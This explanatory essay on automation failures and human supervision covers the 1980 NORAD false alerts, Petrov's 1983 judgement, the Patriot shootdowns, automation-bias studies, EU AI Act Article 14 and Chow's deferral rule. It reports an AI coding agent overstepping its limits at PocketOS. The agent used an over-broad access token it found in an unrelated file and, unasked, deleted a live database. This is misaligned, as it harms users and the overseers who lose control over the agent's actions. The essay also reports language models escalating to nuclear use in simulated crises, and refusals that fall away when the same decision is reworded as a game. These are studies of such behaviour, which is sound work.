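Engineers were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow passed into the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce exactly what had happened. Press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong tape, which *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary, calls a distortion. The collection also quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, a former CIA director, which says a president had three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

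In this case the fault was a connection between the test system and the live system. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit by the General Accounting Office, reports that NORAD then set up a separate test centre for $16 million so that test data could no longer reach the live screens.

The false alarms of June 1980 came from a feature that NORAD had added for reliability. NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that its lines to them were open. These messages had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A chip in the machine that prepared the messages began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

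Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated the false alerts for the US Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC phoned NORAD, which had detected nothing, but SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's screen showed submarine-launched missiles too. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat.

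NORAD's staff could not see the false numbers because their screen received its data by another route. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, adds that NORAD installed a program after 3 June to catch any repeat of the error. On 6 June NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The error returned, the new program did not detect it, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

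The chip could get the engines started, because SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the crews on any indication of an attack, but launching a weapon would have taken many more decisions by senior people. Staff at each post could also compare NORAD's numbers with data that came directly from the satellites and some of the radars. That data showed no sign of an attack.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole "worked properly" and that the country had not been close to nuclear war. Brown agreed that people would have prevented any irreversible action. But he told Carter that the incidents had further weakened his own confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation very serious.

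The senators are probably right about how far the chip's error could have spread within the American system. But switching off the crews' engines reverses an alert only if nobody outside that system has reacted to it. According to the National Security Archive, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might read an American alert as preparation for war and raise their own alert. An unnamed official would not rule it out, and hoped that the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards.

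NORAD's most useful repairs reduced the chip's control over whether crews were alerted. NORAD took the missile numbers out of the line-check message and added a screen that showed its staff what they were sending. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. If another chip failed in the same way, it would no longer send crews to their aircraft.

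### How much an alarm proves

The staff at the command posts had good reason to distrust the alarms on their screens, because nearly all alarms about a very rare event are false, even if the warning system is good.

Suppose there is a one in a million chance that an attack is under way at any given check. The system detects 99% of attacks, and when there is no attack it raises a false alarm in one check out of 10,000. In 100 million checks, there would be about 100 attacks. The system would detect about 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

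Before any alarm, the odds of an attack are 1 to a million. An alarm is 0.99/0.0001, or 9,900, times as likely during an attack as at other times, so it raises the odds 9,900-fold, to about 1 to 101. A second alarm from an independent system multiplies the odds by 9,900 again, which makes them about 98 to 1, or a 99% probability of attack.

If the second system shows nothing, the chance of an attack falls to about one in 10,000, because that system would miss a real attack only 1% of the time. The duty officers of June 1980 were in a similar position: the line from NORAD showed missiles, but the displays fed by the sensors showed none.

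These figures depend on the two systems making independent errors. Suppose instead that some of the first system's false alarms have a cause that always sets off the second system as well:

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Chance that an attack is real after two alarms |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 10% | 9% |
| All | 1% |

If even one false alarm in a hundred affects both systems, alarms from both do not settle whether an attack is under way, and if every false alarm affects both, the second alarm adds no evidence. When screens at both SAC and the Pentagon showed missiles, both sets of numbers came from the same chip. Hart and Goldwater report that the two screens also showed different numbers, which helped persuade the staff that the data were wrong.

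The probability that an alarm signals a real attack depends heavily on how likely an attack was beforehand, which nobody knows. If the chance in a severe crisis is one in 1,000, a single alarm makes an attack about 91% likely. If frightened officers believe that figure when the true chance is one in 100,000, one alarm will make them 91% sure of an attack that is only 9% likely. A warning system can therefore become more dangerous in a crisis even if it makes no more errors than usual.

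Officers had plenty of practice with alarms. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine command post conferences about signals and sensor changes between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four cases escalated to a conference of more senior officers. Of these four, one was a real Soviet missile launch for troop training, and none was an attack.

### Petrov and the five missiles

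Stanislav Petrov received several alarms that probably had one cause. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was commanding a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from new Soviet satellites. The system reported one American missile launch, then four more.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, suggest that the apparent launches were reflected sunlight. The satellite viewed the main American missile field, in Montana, at a grazing angle to reduce the background light reaching its infrared sensors. But the sun, the missile field and the satellite had lined up so that high clouds could reflect sunlight into the sensors. As different clouds began to reflect the light, the computer counted new launches.

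An officer who treated the five reports as independent would have calculated that an attack was almost certain. Petrov judged the reports false, mainly because he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. Physics Today adds that he distrusted the satellites and that ground radar showed nothing unusual. The radar result was weak evidence at first, because the radar could not have detected real missiles until minutes later.

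Petrov's rule about five missiles was a heuristic that could have failed. If the United States had planned to start a war with a few missiles aimed at Soviet command posts, the rule would have led him to dismiss a real attack. He judged correctly that night with little time and poor information, but his success is not evidence that another officer would do the same.

Petrov could not launch missiles, and several higher command centres would have assessed the warning, so popular accounts of him saving the world probably overstate the authority of his post. Forden and colleagues call the launch arrangements of the time unclear, but Soviet forces were organised mainly to retaliate after an attack, so the leadership would probably have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Petrov's judgement still mattered, because confirming the warning would have misled his superiors at a very tense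 time.

The later repair addressed the shared cause. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite over the Atlantic that viewed the same missile fields from a very different angle, so sunlight on clouds could no longer cause false signals in both views at once.

### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and customer records for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and the deletion took nine seconds. The backups also appeared to be gone. Rental firms lost bookings, and some could not find records for customers arriving to collect their cars.

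The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found a mismatch in login details. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it deleted a storage volume that contained the live data, guessing that this would solve the problem.

The agent could act on its bad guess only because of how PocketOS and its cloud provider, Railway, had set up access. The agent found an access token, a kind of digital key, in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. Giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that Railway had not made it obvious which one to choose.

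If a person deleted a volume on Railway's website, it stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but a command sent directly by a program deleted the volume at once. That command also made the backups look unavailable, so one error seemed to have destroyed both the data and the copies. A buggy script with the same token could have done just as much damage.

The deletion turned out to be reversible, although PocketOS had no way of knowing this at the time. Railway kept separate off-site copies for disasters such as the loss of a data centre, and Abdelwahab reports that the customer got everything back. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Restoring the database could not undo the disruption at the rental counters.

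Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs. A deletion now becomes permanent after two days instead of seconds, which is long enough for someone to notice that the database is gone and undo the deletion. The delay does not make agents' guesses more accurate.

Railway's newer connection for AI tools offers only a fixed set of actions, but an agent can still apply a permitted action to the wrong database. Abdelwahab therefore overstates its protection in claiming that it makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. Knight's technicians knew that something was badly wrong when they spread the fault to seven more servers, so Abdelwahab also overstates the claim that people who realise they have made a mistake stop and ask for help, whereas agents tend to keep going.

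### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

Bad luck and design both played a part in all these cases, and researchers have long disagreed about how much can be achieved through better organisation. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both *complex* and *tightly coupled*. In a complex system, parts can interact in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see, so small failures can combine unexpectedly. Tight coupling means that one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack for anyone to step in, so the effects can spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

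On this view, adding safety devices may not help, because every device brings new parts and new interactions. The line-check messages of June 1980 are an example. Perrow also saw a dilemma for managers, because complex systems need people on the spot who can improvise, tightly coupled ones need strict central control, and an organisation can't easily have both. He thought society should give up nuclear weapons and nuclear power, but could tolerate and improve air travel and chemical plants.

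Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to escape the dilemma, including air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers. Carrier crews launch and land jets on a short, crowded, moving deck, yet serious accidents are rare. The researchers attributed this to overlapping checks, constant training and leaders who put safety first. They also found that in an emergency, authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem. Even a junior sailor who notices a danger can stop a landing. Their work became known as the *high-reliability* school.

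The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against the safety record of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose a case that seemed to favour the high-reliability school, because the armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and there had been no accidental nuclear war. Finding many near-disasters even there would be strong evidence for Perrow's view.

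Sagan found many such errors. One came on 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, when operators at a radar in New Jersey reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated such a launch when a satellite came over the horizon, and they mistook the combination for a real missile. Sagan also argued that officials learned too little from the false alerts of 1979 and 1980. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, they blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape when the alerts were symptoms of deeper flaws in the command system. The same alerts could have ended worse during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. Sagan concluded that the evidence supported Perrow more than the high-reliability school.

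GAO testified in 1985 that false events at NORAD had continued despite the repairs, as Perrow would expect. But Bruce Blair, a nuclear command specialist cited by the Archive, wrote in the early 1990s that the failures after 1980 had not triggered any alert measures. If so, NORAD and SAC had learned to contain the errors.

The absence of an accidental nuclear war so far makes a very high annual risk unlikely, but it is compatible with a risk that few people would knowingly accept. The United States has had missile warning radars since about 1960. If the chance of an accidental war had been 1% a year, the chance of getting through the 66 years to 2026 without one would have been 52%. At 5% a year, it would have been 3%.

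Perrow and the Berkeley researchers can both be largely right, because an accident that is inevitable in the long run can still be made much rarer. The high-reliability school faces a greater difficulty, which is that its methods depend on practice. Carrier crews land aircraft every day and learn from small mishaps, but nobody can rehearse a nuclear war under real conditions. An organisation needs errors that are frequent enough to learn from and small enough to survive. Railway had one such error with PocketOS. Boeing began changing its software after the first 737 MAX crash, but the second crash came less than five months later, before the new version was in service.

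### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Language models could also come to hold key positions, and several experiments have put them in charge of imaginary countries. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of opposing sides in a nuclear crisis. The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in about 95% of the 21 games. All-out strategic attacks were rare. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply, and conflicts moved faster when both sides' threats were credible. Under pressure, the models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none made a concession or withdrew.

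These results are a good reason not to assume that a model will share the human reluctance to use nuclear weapons. They are weaker evidence of what a model would do in a real crisis, because no lives are at stake in a game and a model that has learned from strategic theory and thrillers may play a leader the way those texts portray one. All three models are also out of date.

It is also hard to call a choice in such a game an error without knowing what people would have done. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared the choices of 214 national security experts with those of older language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The choices were broadly similar, but the models and the experts differed considerably on particular actions. The broad similarity is not very reassuring if those differences involve the few actions that nobody can reverse.

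*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests models without needing to know the correct decision. Nine models play a game in which two invented nations, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource called oranium. In each round, both sides choose a level of pressure from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (nuclear launch). Levels 6 to 8 are conventional military operations. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, so Beta cannot go above 8, and Alpha must publicly arm its weapons at level 9 before it can launch. The experiment changes the language of the game and keeps everything else the same, including the choices made before round 10. If a model launches in one language and holds back in another, at least one of its decisions depends on something irrelevant.

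The rate of launches in this game is less informative than the difference between languages. Alpha wins by launching and Beta cannot retaliate, so a model playing only to win would launch. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. A safeguard based on such refusals would therefore depend on how the question was worded.

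None of these models could launch a real weapon, and a model that only advised a president would not formally hold a key position. But a president with three to seven minutes to decide and no other analysis might have little choice but to accept the advice. If two advisers agreed after consulting the same model, the second would add no independent confirmation, just as the Pentagon's screen added none in June 1980.

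## Whether people can supervise decisions in the time available

A common response to a fallible component in a key position is to have a person supervise it. To prevent harm, the supervisor must notice a wrong decision, understand it, judge what to do and act before the damage is irreversible. The time this takes depends on the kind of supervision.

### Three forms of supervision

With a *human in the loop*, the machine acts only after a person approves. With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts unless a person intervenes. In a looser arrangement, a person sets limits beforehand, the machine acts alone within them, and a person reviews the results afterwards.

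At the chemical plant, an operator in the loop would have to press a button before the valve could open. An operator on the loop would watch the program and try to stop it from opening the valve when it shouldn't. Under the looser arrangement, a manager might forbid the program to open the valve during cleaning, then read the log every Friday.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe supervision as a loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. These are roughly the four steps of noticing, understanding, judging and acting, and they involve different work in each arrangement:

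| Step | In the loop | On the loop | Limits and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Read the machine's request | Spot a wrong action among many right ones | Foresee errors, then look for them in the records |
| Understand | Work out why the machine wants to act | Work out what it is doing while it carries on | Study the records |
| Judge | Approve or refuse | Let it run or stop it | Choose the limits, then revise them |
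| Act | Answer the request | Reach the controls and use them | Change the system |
| If the person is late | The machine waits, which may do harm | The machine has already acted | The harm stands |

Acting is usually the quickest step, since pressing a button takes about a second, while understanding the problem can take hours. Scharre describes how the operators at Three Mile Island, facing some 2,000 alarms, took eight minutes to discover that an emergency cooling valve was shut, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover another valve stuck open. The crew of Apollo 13 heard a bang and felt a jolt when an oxygen tank exploded, but they and the ground controllers needed 17 minutes to find the cause.

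Someone who reviews decisions afterwards has no such deadline, but may find errors late. Suppose a program makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong, and a reviewer checks 1% of them. The reviewer will find an error about once every ten days, and the program will make about 100 errors in that time. That may be acceptable for refunds, which a company can correct later, but not for decisions about valves or missiles.

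### How long drivers take to resume control

The driver of a partly automated car is on the loop. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of such drivers and found that they took an average of about 2.7 seconds to respond after a warning or hazard appeared. A car travelling at 110 km/h covers more than 80 metres in that time.

Drivers' response times vary widely around the average. In a 2017 simulator experiment, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over when there was no emergency. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and generally longer if they had been busy with another task. People respond faster when the situation is urgent, which explains much of the difference between the two results. But if a designer allows three seconds because that is the average, many drivers will need longer.

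Drivers also need time to regain full control after they take the wheel. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

In most of these experiments, the car detected the need for a takeover and signalled the driver. A component that does not detect its own error gives no such signal. The pilots of the 737 MAX, for example, had to recognise for themselves that the stabiliser was moving because of a bad sensor.

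### Automation bias

Even a supervisor who has enough time may accept the machine's answer too readily. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking it. It leads to errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Psychologists first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) summarises the older medical research. In one review, doctors abandoned a correct judgement for a machine's wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. In another, wrong advice made an incorrect judgement 26% more likely.

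*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

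This matters for the same reason as common-cause failure. Suppose an AI system misreads 5% of scans. An inexperienced radiologist who is right 80% of the time without seeing the AI's answer would correct four-fifths of those errors and leave 1% of scans wrong. If the radiologist sees the AI's wrong answer first and is then right only 20% of the time, 4% stay wrong. The radiologist provides far less protection in the second case because they repeat most of the AI's errors. Radiologists could avoid this by recording their own reading first, but then the AI saves them little time.

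Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts on a real AI system. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the AI's estimate shown. The AI improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases they showed automation bias, abandoning a correct estimate because of wrong advice. This rate is similar to the 6% to 11% found in older studies. Half the images had a time limit, which did not make these reversals more frequent but did make the resulting errors larger, because hurried experts relied more on the AI.

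A trial in lung pathology seems to contradict these results, but the rate of harm it reports doesn't measure how often doctors caught the AI's errors, which is what matters for a supervisor in a key position. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that accuracy fell after AI advice in only 0.6% of observations and rose more often. That percentage counts every observation, including those where the AI was right. If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases and doctors follow it in 30% of those, the harm also comes to 0.6% of all cases. A low figure can therefore mean that the AI is good, that its users are alert, or both.

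Other experiments find effects of varying size:

- In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8. Students lost 9.6 points.
- In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI was right and 40% when it was wrong. Some of this gap may come from cases that were hard for both.
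- In a pilot study made up mostly of nurses, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, although they trusted those less on average. The study contrasts this with 223 dermatologists in 2025, who relied little on AI advice of any kind.

Nearly everyone in these studies does worse when given wrong advice, and less experienced people's performance usually drops more. The size of the drop depends on the task, and probably on how easily people can check the answer themselves.

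Supervisors can also reject advice that is right. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews three randomised trials of doctors using language models. In the 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients better than those without it, but took longer. In the 2026 trial, doctors diagnosed better with AI whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either of the later trials. Such results are one reason some people would forbid human override in certain decisions, but they don't justify removing the doctor, who may still catch rare and dangerous errors that a trial of this size would miss.

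### Approving an agent's actions

Companies that sell AI agents often have the agent ask the user's permission before it acts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well this works with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions in a day of e-mail and travel. Eleven actions were part of the assigned job, and seven went beyond it, for example by posting publicly that the user was travelling or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

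One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI model had flagged. A third group first set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| Supervision | Unrequested actions blocked | Requests per person | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 60% | 18 | 142 seconds |
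| Approve flagged actions | 54% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| Set rules first | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including the rules |

People who approved every action spent about 8 seconds on each. Those who saw only flagged actions spent about 12 seconds on each and did no better, although the model had flagged all seven unrequested actions. The problem was therefore that people approved requests shown on the screen, not that the actions went unnoticed. Even when they had to approve every action, 12 of 34 participants let the agent permanently delete the timesheet.

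The rules did little because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which postponed those decisions until the agent made its request. People in this group approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. The few "never" rules blocked every action they covered. Participants reported feeling in control under all three arrangements, so that feeling did not reliably indicate how well they were protected.

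These results look worse than they are, partly because nothing real was at stake and some participants may have welcomed an action nobody had asked for, such as buying travel insurance for $12. Yan also added people to the rules group without random assignment, and the difference between that group and the one that saw flagged actions was not reliable after a statistical correction. Still, people easily agreed to a deletion, which is a reason to doubt that requiring approval would have saved the PocketOS database.

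Careful checking is harder when there are more cases. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave people 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

An agent fleet would need many more supervisors than most companies could spare. If agents propose 10,000 actions an hour and a person spends eight seconds on each, reviewing them all would take about 22 people working without a break. If those people performed like Yan's participants, they would still let through about four in ten of the unrequested actions.

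### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about factories and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why better machines can make supervision harder. She observed that designers automate a job because they consider people slow and unreliable, but can automate only the parts they know how to specify. The operator is left with the cases that were too hard or too unusual to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

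Meanwhile, operators lose the skills they need for those cases. An operator who regularly runs a process by hand makes small, well-timed adjustments, but becomes clumsier after months of only watching. Knowledge also fades without use, and people learn what works by trying things and seeing the results. Bainbridge suspected that the first generation of automated plants depended on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that later operators would not have that experience.

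To take over, an operator also needs an up-to-date picture of what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators in process plants used to arrive a quarter of an hour or more before their shift to build up this picture. An operator who takes over in response to an alarm doesn't have that time, and may have to decide with very little information.

Experiments since the 1940s have found that even motivated people cannot pay attention for much more than half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Gaube and colleagues still list long passive monitoring among the main obstacles to supervising AI.

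Her most important point here is that if a company installs a computer because it can weigh more information than a person, and do it faster, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens. The operator can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. An operator who disagrees with the computer has to decide whether it made a mistake or accounted for something the operator missed.

At the chemical plant, the program dumps a good batch about once every five years. An operator with a 30-year career would see about six such errors, too few to become good at recognising them. If engineers made the program ten times as reliable, many operators would never see one.

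Bainbridge recommended that operators of automated plants practice regularly, in simulators or by running the plant by hand, and remarked that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training. Airlines train pilots in simulators for rare failures. But trainers can simulate only the faults they have thought of, and Boeing's simulator tests left out the broken sensor that confused the pilots of the 737 MAX.

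### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at those it identifies as threats. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed everyone on board. Scharre uses both cases to show how supervision can fail.

In March a battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as the battery's own. A radio system that lets friendly aircraft identify themselves should have exposed the mistake, but did not. The battery could not fire without human approval, but the operator accepted the classification and approved the shot.

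The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered weapons from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The crew had trained mainly to recognise threats in general, not to identify false alarms. Their battery was also missing communications equipment that would have given them a wider picture of nearby air traffic.

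The American investigators found similar problems. An internal Army investigation criticised the Patriot units' culture for "trusting the system without question." A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The military therefore knew that this system, one of the three safeguards it relied on, was weak.

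After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept the batteries on standby so that they could not fire automatically. On 2 April a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of interference between radars. The operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for an attack. But it was in automatic firing mode, so switching it to "ready" made it fire. The operator either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 fighter and killed the pilot. Investigators never established why it headed for that aircraft.

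No one overrode the operators or took control from them in either case. The operator who approved the shot at the Tornado had a minute to decide, but little information apart from the computer's classification. The operator of the battery that hit the F/A-18 decided to prepare to fire, and the machine acted on that decision as an order to shoot.

Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The error rate per opportunity was tiny, since 60 batteries operated while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions. The Defense Science Board's task force estimated that the batteries had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. With so many chances, even a tiny error rate led to deaths. According to Scharre, the Army has since corrected the faults and changed the training.

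### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human supervision a legal duty for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit and education. It does not cover systems built only for military use. In the current text, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can supervise them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate and proportionate, the supervisor must be able to:

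- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Two people provide more protection than one only if they don't both defer to the system's match.

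These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Its stated reasons are the late preparation of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Systems on the market by those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

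In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) reads Article 14 as requiring a person who can override the system, not just someone who is present. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, also points out that regulators can easily verify that a company appointed and trained a supervisor, but not that the supervisor would catch an error. A regulator could partly test this by inserting known errors into the work and counting how many the supervisor finds.

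Awareness of automation bias probably helps somewhat. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested 175 students who classified invented tissue samples with an AI's help, and found that a warning reduced how much they adopted the AI's bias. Other remedies have done less than their designers hoped. In an experiment cited in *AI Consilium*, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect.

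Article 14 also sets no minimum time. A company could provide a clear display, a trained supervisor and a working stop button for a system whose decisions take effect in half a second. Whether that counts as effective supervision would depend on how courts and regulators read "effectively".

### When supervision works

Defenders of human supervision can reply that these failures happen because people are asked to supervise under impossible conditions. On this view, supervision works if supervisors have enough time, a manageable number of cases, information that does not come from the machine and real authority to refuse. Sterz and colleagues, cited by Faas and colleagues, list similar requirements: the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over one's own behaviour and the intention to do the job properly.

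Several real cases fit the reply fairly well:

| Case | Time available | Independent information | Authority to stop the action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False missile alerts, June 1980 | Minutes | Yes, direct sensor data | Yes | People contained the error |
| Knight Capital | 45 minutes | Some, but hard to read | Unclear | Loss of $460 million |
| 737 MAX | About ten seconds per movement | Confused by the same fault | Yes | Pilots saved one flight in three |
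| Patriot and the Tornado | About a minute | Little | Yes | The operator approved the shot |

These few cases suggest that time alone is not enough, though they cannot prove it and others might not fit. Knight's staff had 45 minutes, and Yan's participants had no deadline. The duty officers of June 1980 had much less time than Knight's technicians, but a separate display showed them that no missiles were coming. Independent information can also be the supervisor's own knowledge that the machine lacks, such as Petrov's belief that a real attack would involve more than five missiles.

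People cannot supervise decisions that take effect within a second, because they cannot even notice them in time. With a few seconds, a practised person can respond to an unmistakable signal with one simple action, as a driver does by braking, but has no time to find out whether the signal is right. With several minutes, a person can check a decision properly, but only if the independent information needed is already at hand and few other cases need attention. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time supervision may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, where nobody may be able to follow what is happening.

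Designers can ease these limits by having people do the slow steps in advance. Knight could have decided in July that staff must disconnect any router that pushed an account past its $2 million limit. Knight would then have done the understanding and judging before the market opened, and a technician would only have had to notice the number and disconnect the router.

A machine can compare a number with a limit faster than any technician can, and a technician's attention lapses after half an hour. A person is more useful in cases the rule's author did not foresee, such as when a technician replaces the pressure sensor during production. These cases also take the longest to understand, so the supervisor needs the most time in the cases where a person is hardest to replace.

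## Automatic limits, safe defaults and handing decisions on

Some safeguards act as fast as the machine, so they do not depend on a supervisor intervening in time. The simplest is *deferral*, in which the machine passes a case to a person or a slower process instead of deciding it. Deferral helps only if the machine can identify which cases to pass on.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong action costs 100, a right one costs nothing and deferral costs 1. If the machine's best action has probability *p* of being right, acting costs (1 − *p*) × 100 on average. At 95% confidence that is 5, so deferring is cheaper. At 99.5% it is 0.5, so acting is cheaper. The two cost the same at 99%. In general, if a wrong action costs *L* and deferral costs *d*, the machine should act only if

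*p* ≥ 1 − *d*/*L*

C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, published the standard form of this rule in 1970. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the cost of deferral, *d*, varies from case to case. Urgency is one reason it would vary. If deferral costs 20 because harm grows while a person thinks, the machine should act at 80% confidence. When there are only two possible answers, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50%, so the machine should never defer once deferral costs more than half as much as an error.

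The expected loss from deferring a decision also includes the person's mistakes. If a wrong decision counts as a loss of 100 and the reviewer's time as a loss of 1, a reviewer who gets 10% of the deferred cases wrong raises the average loss per deferral from 1 to 11. The confidence the machine needs to decide on its own then falls from 99% to 89%.

The two errors often have very different costs. At the chemical plant, dumping a good batch costs $200,000 and missing a runaway reaction costs $100 million. The operator would respond too late to a runaway reaction, so the program has to decide. Dumping the batch is cheaper on average whenever the chance of a runaway reaction is above 0.2%.

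If the vessel could hold the reaction for ten minutes, the program would have time to call the operator. Suppose a check takes $100 of the operator's time and always gives the right answer. The program should open the valve by itself only if its estimated probability of a runaway reaction is above 99.95%, and ignore the alarm only if that probability is below one in a million. Otherwise it should call the operator.

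### Whether a machine's confidence means anything

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. If a machine reports 99% confidence but is right only 90% of the time, acting leads to an average loss of 10, compared with 1 for deferring.

However, the probabilities only need to be accurate enough to put each case on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%.

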